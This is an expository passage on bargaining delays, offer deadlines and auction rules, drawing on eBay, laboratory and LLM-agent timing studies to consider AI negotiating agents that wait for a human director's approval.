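A slow reply from either side makes the other less willing to make another counteroffer. Buyers who are kept waiting mostly give up instead, so a seller's delay makes the deal more likely to fail, while sellers who are kept waiting more often accept the buyer's offer.

Fong and Waisman attribute this to buyers having better alternatives on eBay. A buyer tired of waiting can look for a similar item from someone else, whereas a seller may not know when the next offer will arrive. The averages in the table fit this explanation. Buyers decline more than half of the counteroffers they receive, so it takes little to make them decline another. Sellers are more inclined to accept than to decline, so they tend to accept when further haggling looks unpromising.

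But a buyer's delay also makes sellers a little more likely to decline, and overall it has no clear effect on the chance of a sale or the price. For items listed at less than $29, doubling the buyer's delay lowers the chance of a sale by about 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 60%, and doesn't make sellers more likely to accept.

The risk of a slow reply probably depends on which side can more easily go elsewhere, rather than which side is buying. An AI purchasing agent with five interchangeable suppliers is in a similar position to the eBay buyer. If it needs a part that only one company makes, it is closer to the eBay seller, and the supplier could lose interest while the agent waits for human approval. The software firm's customer can probably buy from other vendors, so the firm should expect to be treated like an eBay seller.

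### What people read into a delay

*Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987) offers an explanation for why waiting might change the other side's behaviour even when the offer is the same. In its model, the parties choose how long to wait between offers, and they use the wait to show how strong their position is. Suppose one seller would gain $50 from a deal and another would gain $5, and each loses 1% of that gain for every hour of delay. Ten hours cost the first seller $5 and the second 50 cents. Because the second seller loses much less by waiting, a buyer who has waited ten hours has some reason to think that the seller doesn't need the deal and won't move far on price.

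The delay in Admati and Perry's model remains even when the parties can exchange offers almost instantly. Faster software would not by itself produce immediate agreement, because a buyer waits to prove that they place a low value on the good. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* extends the idea to the more realistic case where neither side knows what the deal is worth to the other. The party that expects to gain most concedes first, and every worthwhile trade eventually happens after some delay. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* shows that if the seller can break off and sell elsewhere, a buyer who places a low value on the good is less able to prove it by waiting, and the seller can end up worse off for having the option.

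Behaviour on eBay partly fits the theory. Sellers who listed an item above the price of similar goods took longer to counter, and so did buyers whose first offers were low. But Cramton's model predicts that the parties settle within two offers, and 13.7% of the successful eBay negotiations took three or more. Fong and Waisman note that they can't observe anyone's intentions. Buyers might infer that a slow seller is patient or has other customers, or they might lose interest.

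A wait for approval is a poor signal of how much a firm wants a deal. The director's meeting lasts until 3:30 whether the firm would gain $6,000 from the contract or $60. If a buyer mistakes the wait for indifference, both sides may lose a deal.

According to the theory, people reply slowly when they have little to gain, but psychologists have evidence that people are slow when their options seem about equally good. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, tested this with students who bargained over vouchers. Only the buyer knew what a voucher was worth, between 0 and 100 units of play money that the researchers later converted to dollars. The seller named a price, and the buyer had 11 seconds to accept or reject it. If the buyer rejected it, the seller could name a second price, but any gains were then 20% smaller.

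Buyers took longer to reject a price when rejecting it meant giving up more. At a price of 40, a buyer with a voucher worth 60 took longer to refuse than a buyer with one worth 50. When sellers could see how long the rejection had taken, they set a higher second price for slow buyers. In the experiment that displayed the times in writing, sellers earned an average of 14.1 units after a rejection, compared with 11.6 when they bargained without the times. Buyers who knew that sellers could see their timing answered faster, but their speed still partly revealed how much their vouchers were worth.

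In an experiment where sellers had to watch for the moment the buyer decided, neither side used that timing in the first half. Both did in the second half, after the instructions had drawn attention to it. Konovalov and Krajbich also asked 179 people who bargain what they pay attention to, and 44% chose the time the other person takes to respond, second only to the amount of the offer.

The same thing happens between firms, at least when students or other volunteers play the firms. *The Value of Response Time Information in Supply Chain Bargaining* (Chen, Zhao and Thonemann, 2023) reports two laboratory experiments in which a retailer proposed wholesale prices to a supplier whose production costs were private. When the retailer could see the supplier's response times, it opened with lower proposals, final prices were lower, and the supplier earned less. The retailer gained more than the supplier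 lost, so their combined earnings rose, but a supplier whose agent reveals information through its response times would still be worse off.

### Slow rejections on eBay

Laboratory decisions take seconds, but Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, found the same pattern over hours and days in about a million eBay exchanges. As offers rose from 20% of the list price to the full price, the median time sellers took to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8 hours. Their median time to reject rose from 1.3 hours for the lowest offers to 1.8 hours for offers at 70% of the list price.

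Buyers took longer to reject a seller's counteroffer the closer it came to their own price, with the time rising from about 3 hours to 5.6. Sellers took only about half an hour longer to reject good offers, so the phrase "hours longer" in the paper's summary fits only the buyers. Cotet and colleagues also made 3,586 offers on trading cards and chose their sizes more or less at random. Sellers again accepted higher offers faster. They also rejected higher offers more slowly, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

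On eBay, sellers who were slow to reject a first offer were more likely to accept a second one of the same size. But buyers in every category of goods were less likely to make another offer after a slow rejection, so they tended to give up when a slightly better offer had the best chance of success.

Cotet and colleagues tested three explanations and found support for none of them. The first was that impatient buyers move on to other sellers, but buyers made fewer offers elsewhere after a slow rejection. The second was that buyers pay the list price to avoid more haggling, but for waits of up to about eight hours, they did so less often the longer they waited. The third was that buyers lose interest in something they wanted on impulse, but the effect was not stronger for impulse purchases. The researchers could not identify the exact items, though, so they may have missed buyers who found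 the same item from another seller.

A slow counteroffer seems to mean something different from a slow rejection. In the same data, sellers countered generous offers sooner than poor ones, so a buyer who waits a long time for a counteroffer may be right to feel discouraged. This fits Fong and Waisman's results. The counteroffer pattern is less certain than the pattern for acceptances because it did not reappear in the trading-card experiment.

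An AI agent's reply times could reveal much more than a person's, since a person may be slow for many reasons besides a close decision. If an agent answers in seconds whenever its mandate covers an offer and takes an hour whenever it doesn't, the buyer can tell exactly which offers it had to refer. Suppose the software buyer asks for 14% off and gets an immediate yes, then asks for 16% on the next contract and waits until the afternoon. The buyer now knows roughly where the agent's authority ends. Another wait at 18% and an instant refusal at 25% would show roughly where the ask-first band ends too.

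Some eBay sellers already have an arrangement like this. They can set one price above which eBay automatically accepts an offer and another below which it declines. Sellers who set both let eBay handle offers outside that range and decide on the rest themselves. About 16% of sellers set both prices, while 62% set neither. Cotet and colleagues left these sellers out of their analysis of response times, and Fong and Waisman did not count automatic replies, so neither study shows whether buyers worked out the limits from the timing.

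### How many deals fail anyway

A deal lost after a slow reply may have failed for another reason. Bargaining often fails even when some price would suit both sides, because neither knows how far the other would go. Freyberger and Larsen (2025), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimated how often this happens on eBay. They could not observe what an item was worth to each side, so they inferred the range of values that could explain the offers people made and accepted. For the median product, 37% of negotiations failed even when the buyer valued the item more than the seller did. Their December 2023 draft put the figure at 35%.

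In Cramton's model the 37% would be zero, because every worthwhile trade eventually happens. The 37% must include some negotiations that failed partly because someone was slow, so it isn't the failure rate without delay. Still, doubling a seller's delay changes the chance of a sale by only about one percentage point, while more than a third of the worthwhile negotiations for a typical product fail.

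Suppose a firm reviews 100 referrals where a deal would have suited both sides and finds that 40 failed. If 37 would have failed without the referral, the firm lost only three deals by asking the director. To estimate that loss, the firm would have to compare its referrals with similar negotiations in which the agent answered at once. Reliably detecting a difference between 37% and 40% takes about 4,000 negotiations in each group, which few firms have. A sales manager who remembers losing two customers to a slow approval can't tell from those cases whether approvals are the problem. The eBay percentage is also no guide to the failure rate in business software, where the sums are larger and the parties usually talk more.

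### When the other side knows that an AI is waiting for a person

In all of these studies, people had to guess why the reply was slow. If slow replies do harm because they look like indifference, an AI agent that explains the wait should avoid some of that harm.

The closest evidence comes from offers that buyers made between midnight and five in the morning, when the seller was probably asleep. Fong and Waisman found that delays of more than six hours had a significantly smaller effect after these offers than after offers made at busier times. People apparently make allowances when a delay has an innocent cause. Nobody told these buyers that the seller was asleep, so a clear explanation might work better, or worse if the buyer doesn't believe it.

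Buyers have some reason to doubt an agent that says "I need to check with my director", since it could say this just as easily when it is stalling. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that an employer who wants to hide how keen it is on a candidate could announce in advance when it will reply. A firm could do the same by telling every buyer at the start that it answers non-standard requests at noon and at four. Buyers can check whether the firm keeps to this schedule, and if it does, they can't tell from a wait until four how much it wants the contract.

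Announcing the times does not hide the limits of the agent's mandate if standard requests still get an instant answer. The firm could hold all its answers until noon or four, but it would then lose the advantage of speed in negotiations where its agent has full authority. Based on the eBay estimates, that advantage could be several percentage points for each counteroffer. The secrecy may be worth the lost speed to a firm that sells the same product to the same buyers every month, but probably not to one that meets each buyer once, because a single slow answer reveals little that the buyer can use later.

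Buyers who know the agent is an AI may also find a 95-minute wait longer than they would with a salesperson, because they expect software to be quick and the agent has answered everything else in ten seconds. Explaining the delay only helps with what the buyer believes about the firm. It doesn't stop a competitor's offer from arriving in the meantime or the buyer from losing interest in the product.

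None of the eBay or laboratory studies above tests any of this. Fong and Waisman could see whether a seller had sent a message with a counteroffer but couldn't read it, so they can't tell whether an apology or a reason made a difference. In a fairly simple experiment, agents would wait the same length of time in every negotiation, and researchers would randomly choose whether to tell the buyer nothing, that a salesperson was checking with a manager, or that an AI agent was waiting for a person's approval. Comparing how many buyers stayed, and what they paid, would show how much of the damage comes from the silence and how much from the wait.

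## How often do offers expire before a principal can answer?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the deals that AI or human negotiators lost while waiting for their principals. A firm could make its own count from the times of approval requests and answers in its sales software, leaving out offers its principal would have refused. Without such a count, the best guide is a comparison of how long offers stay open and how long people take to answer.

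### Response windows and reply times

Response windows vary widely by market. Sellers commonly hold a written business quote open for 30 days or more. Employers often give candidates a few days to two weeks, and investors give start-ups about as long to accept a term sheet, a short outline of a proposed investment. In the United States, people bidding for a house often give the owner one to three days. These windows are customs rather than measured averages, and they shrink when a market is busy.

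Reply times are easier to measure. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, studied email among two million Yahoo users. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and about 90% within a day. These figures leave out messages that nobody answered, and they count "I'll look at this later" as a reply. Requests from software can get quicker answers when people are at their desks, as they did in Electric Elves, but its users took far longer to answer harder questions.

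The slowest replies matter most. The median reply took 47 minutes, but up to a tenth took more than a day. With that median, almost every reply would have come within a day if the chance of a reply stayed the same however long the message had waited. A director who has been silent for three hours is therefore less likely to answer in the next hour than one who has just received the message.

The table compares these reply times with common offer windows. The last column uses the earlier illustration's assumptions that the agent refers 20% of offers to the principal and that the principal would have approved half of those that expire.

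| Offer | Common window | Answers that come too late | Wanted deals lost per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer that expires on the spot | none to a few minutes | more than half | 5 to 10 |
| Same-day business offer | about two hours | 10% to 50% | 1 to 5 |
| House offer | one to three days | up to 10% | up to 1 |
| Job offer or term sheet | a few days to two weeks | a few per cent at most | well under 1 |
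| Written business quote | 30 days or more | almost none | close to 0 |

The last two rows are guesses, because the email figures don't show how many replies take longer than a few days. The table also assumes that the agent asks as soon as the offer arrives and that one person can decide.

Nights and weekends make short windows much riskier. Someone who works from nine to five, Monday to Friday, is at work for 40 of the week's 168 hours. If offers arrive at random times, 70% of two-hour windows contain no working time, compared with 24% of one-day windows and 10% of two-day windows. A three-day window always contains some working time, except around public holidays.

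A human salesperson gets most offers when both sides are at work, so few arrive at three in the morning. An AI agent can bargain at that hour with a buyer on another continent. If the agent received offers at random times and each stayed open for two hours, the firm would lose at least 7 deals it wanted per 100 offers unless it kept somebody on call.

A firm that sells on 30-day quotes therefore faces little risk that an offer will expire before a principal answers. The risk is mainly to firms whose customers want an answer the same day, and its size depends on how often customers set such deadlines.

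### Why people make exploding offers

Negotiators usually make exploding offers to stop the other side from looking for a better offer. Lippman and Mamer's *Exploding Offers* models a buyer who wants an asset from an owner with limited time to sell it. The buyer can leave the offer open until the owner's time runs out, or make one that the owner must answer immediately.

Suppose the buyer offers 100, and the owner has a 50% chance of finding someone else who will pay 120. If the offer stays open, the owner keeps looking and the buyer gets the asset half the time. Suppose instead that the offer expires at once. If the owner would otherwise be left with nothing, looking further is worth only 60 on average, so the owner accepts. But if the owner could fall back on a sale at 95, looking further is worth 107.5, so the owner refuses. The same short deadline can make the purchase certain or impossible,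 depending on the owner's fallback, and Lippman and Mamer conclude that "almost anything can occur".

A buyer who sets a short deadline hopes to force a quick yes, but an agent with no authority to accept can't give one, so the buyer gets a refusal or silence. A buyer who understood this would allow more time.

*Ultimatum Deadlines* (Tang, Bearden and Tsetlin, 2009) studies a game in which a proposer makes an offer and chooses when it expires, while a responder searches for alternatives. Each responder has a shortest acceptable deadline. If the proposer knows everything the responder knows, the proposer's best choice is exactly that deadline. If the proposer is unsure of the responder's situation, a longer deadline is better, unless the uncertainty is very large.

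If a firm's director takes three hours to approve a discount, a buyer's offer that depends on one has to stay open at least that long, however attractive it is. A buyer who doesn't know this may allow only two hours, and both sides then lose a deal they wanted. Announcing approval times at the start reduces that risk and may also soften the effect of a slow reply.

Some buyers will still set deadlines that are too short, even for their own interests. When people played the game in *Ultimatum Deadlines*, proposers tended to make this mistake, while the shortest deadline responders would accept was, on average, the one that would have earned them the most. Part of the loss from expired offers therefore comes from proposers' mistakes, and a firm can't prevent that part by predicting what a sensible buyer would do.

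Exploding offers can also backfire after the other side accepts. In hiring experiments, responders who accepted an offer could then raise or lower the proposer's earnings. Proposers who made exploding offers earned substantially less, mostly because the people they had rushed retaliated, yet many proposers still made them. They made fewer when the experimenters had them think through the consequences first. An AI negotiator may not be inclined to retaliate, but the people who deliver the service under a rushed contract might be.

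Time pressure can also lead people to refuse offers. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the other person refuses, both get nothing. In one experiment, responders refused about 60% of offers under a tight time limit and about 20% without one. The difference disappeared when people played repeatedly, so experienced buyers and sellers may react less strongly to time pressure.

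### Markets where exploding offers become the custom

In some markets short deadlines are normal because employers or buyers are trying to act before their competitors. The hiring of recent law graduates as clerks by US federal judges is a well-known case. *The New Market for Federal Judicial Clerks* (Avery, Jolls, Posner and Roth, 2007) quotes an applicant whose judge left three voicemails during a 35-minute flight. The judge made an offer in the first, urged a prompt answer in the second and withdrew the offer in the third. The applicant didn't need anyone's approval to accept, so a faster approval process would not have helped.

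Niederle and Roth (2004), in *Market Culture*, ran a laboratory market in which the quality of applicants became clearer over time, so firms that hired early had less information. When firms could make exploding offers and applicants could not back out after accepting, firms hired too early. The results were inefficient, and more firms and applicants would have preferred each other to the matches they got. When the researchers removed either condition, firms hired later and the matches improved.

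Exploding offers did much less harm when an acceptance was not binding. In such cases, an agent waiting for approval could accept in time and the principal could still withdraw. For example, most of a term sheet has no legal force, and in England either side can abandon a house sale until they exchange contracts. But if a firm withdrew often, others would soon stop believing its acceptances.

A market can also change its rules. Niederle and Roth helped redesign how US gastroenterology fellows, doctors training as specialists, are hired, using a central clearinghouse. The new policy let applicants back out of offers they had accepted early, so hospitals had less to gain from making early offers. A single company can't change its industry's customs like this, but a large online marketplace could set a minimum response window, much as eBay gives every offer 48 hours.

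### Whether the deadline is real

There also seems to be no count of how often people mean the deadlines they state, or would extend them if asked. Liu scripted the counterparty to bluff, so its behavior can't be used to estimate how often people bluff. The incentives suggest that bluffs are common in some markets.

Armstrong and Zhou explain in *Exploding offers* why a car dealer might offer a first-time visitor a discount that disappears if the visitor comes back later. More visitors buy immediately, and those who return pay more. When such an offer expires, the customer can usually still buy the car. An AI purchasing agent that waits too long for approval therefore loses the discount but not the purchase, and a firm that counted every lapsed discount as a lost purchase would greatly overstate how much it loses by waiting.

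A discount of this kind works only if customers believe that the price will rise. In the same analysis, if shoppers expect the price to stay the same and can compare sellers without spending time or money, the seller gains nothing by raising it for those who come back. If comparing sellers does take time or money, it is less clear whether the seller gains. A dealer who would profit from selling tomorrow at today's price has an incentive to do so, whatever the salesperson said.

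Offers can also end before their stated deadline. In 1874 John Dodds offered to sell George Dickinson some property for £800 and promised to keep the offer open until nine on Friday morning. On Thursday he agreed to sell it to someone else. In *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), the English Court of Appeal held that Dodds was free to do this, because Dickinson had given nothing in return for the promise to wait.

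Some other places have stricter rules on withdrawing offers. In most US states, a merchant who promises in a signed document to hold open an offer to buy or sell goods must keep that promise for up to three months. German law makes offers binding by default until the time for accepting them ends. The earlier result that an agent loses nothing by asking before a fixed deadline is therefore more likely to hold for a German machine-parts contract than for an English house sale.

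The simplest way for an agent to test a deadline is to ask for more time and give a reason. A buyer whose budget committee meets at four may be unable to wait, but one who chose four o'clock to hurry the seller can easily wait until noon the next day. If half of the deadlines a firm would miss could be extended, the losses in the table would also fall by half. Asking may make the firm look keen, but that does less harm than letting a good offer expire without a reply.

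### The deadline effect

Even a long window helps little if the two sides leave the hardest terms until its last few minutes, and people often do. In experiments that Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker reported in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), pairs of people bargained against a time limit, and their agreements clustered at the very end. There is little risk in holding out while plenty of time remains, since the other side might give way first, but holding out near the deadline risks the whole deal.

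This timing is bad for an agent with a limited mandate. Early offers are usually far from a deal, so the agent can refuse or counter them without asking anyone. The terms that both sides could accept, and that the agent needs approval for, tend to come last. Suppose the software buyer demands 25% off until 3:50, then comes down to 18%. The director has ten minutes to answer, even though the talks began at two.

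If principals reply about as quickly as people answer email, an agent must ask by 3:13 to have even a 50% chance of an answer before 4:00. That leaves the buyer and the agent 73 minutes to settle on terms, rather than two hours. The risk of an offer expiring unanswered is greatest in negotiations where both sides hold out longest, which may well be those with the most money at stake.

A referral can also do harm by using up bargaining time. At Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students bargained in pairs over how to divide a salary budget. The share of pairs that failed to agree was 4.5% with ten minutes to bargain, 31% with 90 seconds, and 38% with 45 seconds. Even pairs with 45 seconds had time for several offers, so typing speed was not the main problem. Time pressure did the most damage when the first proposals were far apart.

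Hurried pairs that did agree settled on much the same terms as the others. For a firm, then, an approval that arrives at 3:55 with the instruction "try 17% first" may endanger the deal without improving the price. More encouragingly, Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) pooled earlier studies in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* and found that time pressure usually made people concede and cooperate more. All of these negotiations lasted minutes, and none of the negotiators had to wait for a superior.

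### Can AI negotiators keep track of time?

An AI agent needs to know how much time is left if it is to ask for approval early enough. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested the effect of this information on pairs of AI agents negotiating seven terms of a job, including salary, holiday and location. The agents had four, five or six minutes, and each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. In one condition the agents had no clock and learned the time limit only at the start. In the other they also saw the seconds remaining at every turn.

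Agents using the version of GPT-5.1 that then ran ChatGPT reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they knew only the time limit, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when they saw the time remaining. The gain was largest for the longest limit, where deals rose from 11% to 56% of negotiations.

The agents could negotiate, since the same model reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time when the researchers replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine turns. Agents that saw the countdown had more than six times the odds of accepting an offer of the same value, but their offers were no better. The pairs in the timed talks were mostly letting good deals lapse. Their final offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, whereas their alternatives were worth only 9,000.

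The results varied widely between models.

| Model | Deals when told only the limit | Deals when shown the time left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1, ChatGPT version | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0% | 3.7% |

Some of the low scores have little to do with the clock. GPT-5 spent so long reasoning that it sent only about two and a half messages per negotiation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely reached a deal in any condition, so it may have struggled with this kind of negotiation. In a second, harder scenario, GPT-5.1 closed at most 5% of deals even with the countdown.

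The time limits were also very tight. When the researchers removed the simulated speaking time, GPT-5.1 given 30 seconds closed 1% of deals without the countdown and 84% with it. Given two minutes or more, it closed every deal either way. An agent that has an afternoon to negotiate and can make the decision itself is therefore unlikely to run out of time in the same way. If it has to ask a director, it may need to do so at least an hour before the deadline, so it can ask too late even when the offer has plenty of time left.

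An agent that misjudges the time will ask too late, or keep haggling and never ask. Showing it a clock helps but may not be enough. In the same experiments, GPT-5.1 made more deals when told at every turn to act with urgency than when told exactly how many seconds were left. Repeating the original time limit helped much less, and it didn't help GPT-5 mini at all.

Telling agents to work out the remaining time had mixed results in reruns with the same models in May 2026. GPT-5.1's deal rate rose from 2% to 36%, higher than with the countdown. GPT-4.1's rose from 43% to 56%, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 16% to 14%. A firm can't assume an instruction that works for one model will work for its replacement. Having ordinary software prompt the agent at a set time to send the request would be safer.

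### Newer models

That experiment used only models from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), in which newer agents could check a clock and were told to work on a task for a full set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%.

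Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. When asked for the shortest time on each task, it usually ran over, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. When asked for the longest, it usually stopped early. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12.1 times as long. This difference remained when the researchers swapped the software around the models, so it came mainly from the models themselves.

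Most of Astra's misses were small overruns, with a median of about 15%. In a two-hour negotiation, that would mean answering 18 minutes late, at 4:18, well after the buyer's offer had expired. But most of the overruns came on the shortest requests, where 15% could be a few seconds. The agents' instructions also asked for a full period of work, so running slightly over wasn't a serious error. An agent with a strict deadline might stop in time.

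The newer models still depended on outside time cues. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed them and asked the agents how long a finished run had taken, Sol's typical error grew fivefold, Astra's 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold. A negotiating agent should therefore see the current time and the offer's expiry time together, in the same time zone.

The negotiator also has to act at the right moment, for instance by applying its default at 3:59 if the principal hasn't answered. *Words to World* (2026) tested a related skill by having agents schedule actions in a simulated home while conditions changed. Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of 15 tasks, and Astra and Sol on 8 each. That is too few tasks to rank the agents reliably, but each missed a requirement on at least a third of them. Some weaker set-ups never scheduled the later action. A simple timer can trigger the action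 more reliably than a language model can.

Even an agent with a perfect clock would not know how long the director takes to reply. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that models have no basis for estimating a user's response time. Models also misjudged how long they would take themselves. GPT-5's estimates before a task were typically six times too long, and GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for some tasks that took ten minutes. An agent that overestimates might decide that there is no time to ask, and one that underestimates might ask too late.

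The firm can use its own records to estimate how quickly the director will answer. If nine out of ten of the director's past answers came within 70 minutes, an agent that wants a 90% chance of an answer by four must ask by 2:50, or slightly earlier to leave time to send the acceptance. If nine out of ten took up to a day, even asking at the start of a two-hour window would be too late for a 90% chance. The agent should then ask as soon as a discount above 15% looks likely, before the buyer has settled on 18%.

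## What happens in auctions and markets that move in seconds?

The software seller's agent has two hours to reach its director. Some markets allow only minutes, and others close before a person could notice a request for approval. Firms still control what their software does in these markets, mostly by making decisions in advance. The table lists the markets roughly from slowest to fastest. The times for bond quotes and advertising are industry customs, and the rest come from official rules or measurements.

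| Market | Time to respond | Can the bidder or trader ask someone? | What replaces asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 3G auction, 2000 | hours, plus recess days | yes, even the board | little |
| US Auction 113, 2026 | rounds of one or two hours | yes, if the person is on call | limits entered in advance |
| Online auction with a fixed close | days, but only seconds after a late bid | not after a late bid | maximum bids |
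| Electronic request for a bond quote | seconds to about 20 minutes | sometimes | automatic quotes for small trades |
| Online advertising auction | about a tenth of a second | no | preset bids and budgets |
| Race to trade on a stock exchange | 5 to 10 millionths of a second | no | limits checked before each order |

### Spectrum auctions

Governments often sell rights to radio frequencies through auctions with many rounds. In the British auction of third-generation (3G) mobile licences, 13 companies competed for five licences. The National Audit Office's *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001) gives the rules. In every round, a bidder had to hold the highest bid on a licence, make a new bid or use one of its three waivers, which let it sit out a round. Once only eight bidders remained, each could also call up to two recess days, which stopped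 the bidding for everyone. Nobody could withdraw a bid, so a company had to get any permission it needed before bidding.

The auction took 150 rounds over seven weeks, or about four rounds per working day. The economist Peter Cramton, who advised the National Audit Office, wrote that this gave bidders ample time to go back to their boards for more money. Bidders had been seeking up to £2 billion in funding per licence, and the cheapest licence sold for just over £4 billion. A team unable to go back to its board would probably have dropped out at about half the final price.

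It is less clear that the boards decided well. They approved bids near the peak of a stock-market boom, while watching their rivals bid. Cramton describes bidders asking why a licence worth so much to a competitor was not worth as much to them. The debts of the major European mobile groups roughly doubled or tripled during 2000, though the licences were only part of the reason. The government raised £22.5 billion, when its advisers had expected £1 billion to £3 billion. The boom and the number of bidders also pushed up prices, so nobody can say how much of the extra revenue came from giving bidders time to consult their boards.

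Cramton warned that a slow auction can raise bidders' expenses and reduce their interest, and suggested running more rounds per day as one remedy. The Dutch 3G auction that summer fitted 305 rounds into 14 days.

In June 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held Auction 113, which sold 200 licences for $3.57 billion. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses* (2026) scheduled two two-hour rounds on the first day and three one-hour rounds on each later day, with results usually available within 15 minutes. After a round that ended at 11:00, a bidder had from about 11:15 until the next round closed at 2:00 to consult someone. A director with a 10% chance of being free in each quarter-hour would miss that window 31% of the time. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake can avoid this by keeping its director in the room.

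Auction 113 had no waivers. The FCC (2025) explained that this type of auction has to identify the exact price at which only one bidder still wants a licence, and waivers would make that price uncertain. If a bidder submits nothing, the system treats this as a request to drop out at the price where the round began. The bidder may also permanently lose some or all of its right to bid in later rounds.

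Silence is in effect treated as declining, whereas a waiver keeps the bidder in the auction. But the system does not let the last interested bidder drop out, so a company that has gone silent can still win the licence and have to pay for it. The FCC proposed giving each bidder three waivers in its auction of FM radio permits, due to start in February 2027, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

In Auction 113, a bidder could avoid missing a round by entering a limit in advance. In the FCC's example, a licence costs $1,000 and the bidder will pay up to $1,800. The system keeps bidding until the price reaches $1,800, and the bidder can change the limit in any round before then. Prices initially rose by 10% per round when more than one bidder wanted a licence. A principal who reviewed the limit every evening would have had to set it about a third above the current price to stay in the bidding through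 the next day's three rounds.

The rules also limit each company to three named people who can bid for it, and each of them needs their own security token. An AI agent could work out the bids, but the FCC accepts them only through those people.

### Maximum bids and last-minute bidding

On eBay, a buyer can enter a maximum bid and leave. The site then bids for the buyer, offering just enough each time to stay ahead, as Roth and Ockenfels describe in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*. If one buyer's maximum is $500 and the next highest is $430, the first buyer wins for slightly more than $430.

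Because the runner-up's bid sets the price, a buyer has little to gain by entering less than the item is worth to them. The site hides the buyer's maximum from rivals while it is the highest. A principal can therefore hand over its reservation value without the harm Liu found when AI negotiators disclosed theirs.

A maximum bid works badly when the principal sets it below what the item is worth to them. Suppose an item is worth $500 to the principal, who tells the agent to bid up to $400 and ask before going higher. Five seconds before the close, a rival enters a maximum of $420. The agent has no time to ask, and the principal loses an item they could have won for about $430. An agent that needs permission for each increase raises its bids in steps, and Ockenfels and Roth (2005) found that bidding late can be the best response to such bidders because it gives them no time to reply.

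Amazon ran auctions at the time too, but they stayed open until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Roth and Ockenfels found significantly more late bidding on eBay. Experienced bidders bid late more often than novices on eBay, and less often on Amazon. The two sites might have attracted different people, so Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth compared the rules in controlled experiments (*An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, 2005). They found that the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference.

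Ten minutes is long enough to reach a principal who has agreed to stand by, but not most others, since the median email reply in the Yahoo data took 47 minutes. An agent bidding under Amazon's rule would still do best with a maximum bid agreed in advance, and could use the extension in the occasional auction where the principal wants to reconsider.

Principals are more likely to reconsider when they can learn something about the item from the bidding. A collector who sees two dealers competing for a vase has some reason to think it is genuine. Roth and Ockenfels found more late bidding for antiques than for computers, which makes sense if experts wait to hide their interest. The principal then learns what the experts think too late to raise the limit.

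### Bond quotes and advertising

Many bonds trade too rarely to have a continuously updated price. An investor who wants to sell one can electronically ask several dealers for prices. The dealers may have a few seconds or about 20 minutes to reply, depending on the bond and the trading platform.

Dealers commonly let software answer small requests for frequently traded bonds and send large or unusual ones to a human trader. This resembles the software seller's 15% ceiling, but the trader is already at a desk and usually has authority to quote. A trader who needs a manager's approval depends on the manager being nearby.

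Some currency dealers keep a "last look", a fraction of a second after the customer accepts in which the dealer's software can check the trade and still reject it. That is far too short for a person to use. Customers have complained that dealers use it to back out when the price moves in the customer's favour.

Online advertising leaves even less time. When someone opens a web page, an advertising exchange invites bids for the ad space on it. OpenRTB, a technical standard for these auctions, lets the exchange state its deadline in milliseconds, commonly 100. A person takes about 250 milliseconds just to react to something on a screen.

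Advertisers set their maximum bids, target audiences and daily budgets beforehand and review the results later. They can accept this because one mistake costs only a fifth of a cent at $2 per thousand advertisements. But a million mistakes cost $2,000, so the daily budget protects the advertiser more than the limit on each bid does. An AI negotiator that closes thousands of small contracts creates a similar risk, because every discount could be under 15% and the total could still be more than the firm can afford.

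These markets can do without referrals to a human partly because the parties mostly need to agree on only a price and a quantity. The software buyer wants three years, a discount and perhaps a break clause, and the firm can't reduce these terms to one maximum bid. The speed of advertising auctions is therefore weak evidence that a contract negotiator needs as much authority as a bidding program.

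### Trading in millionths of a second

On a stock exchange, traders leave offers open for anyone to accept. When news changes what a share is worth, fast firms race to accept the outdated offers, while the traders who made them race to cancel them. Ordinary trading records show only the winner. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses 2.2 billion London Stock Exchange messages about shares in the FTSE 350 index, covering 43 trading days in autumn 2015. This data includes failed attempts to trade or cancel.

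For each of the largest companies' shares, a race occurred about once a minute. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They accounted for about 20% of trading volume, and six firms had more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half the smallest amount by which a share price can change. The researchers estimate that racing costs traders 0.005% of the value they trade across the market, or $50 on a $1 million trade, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake worldwide.

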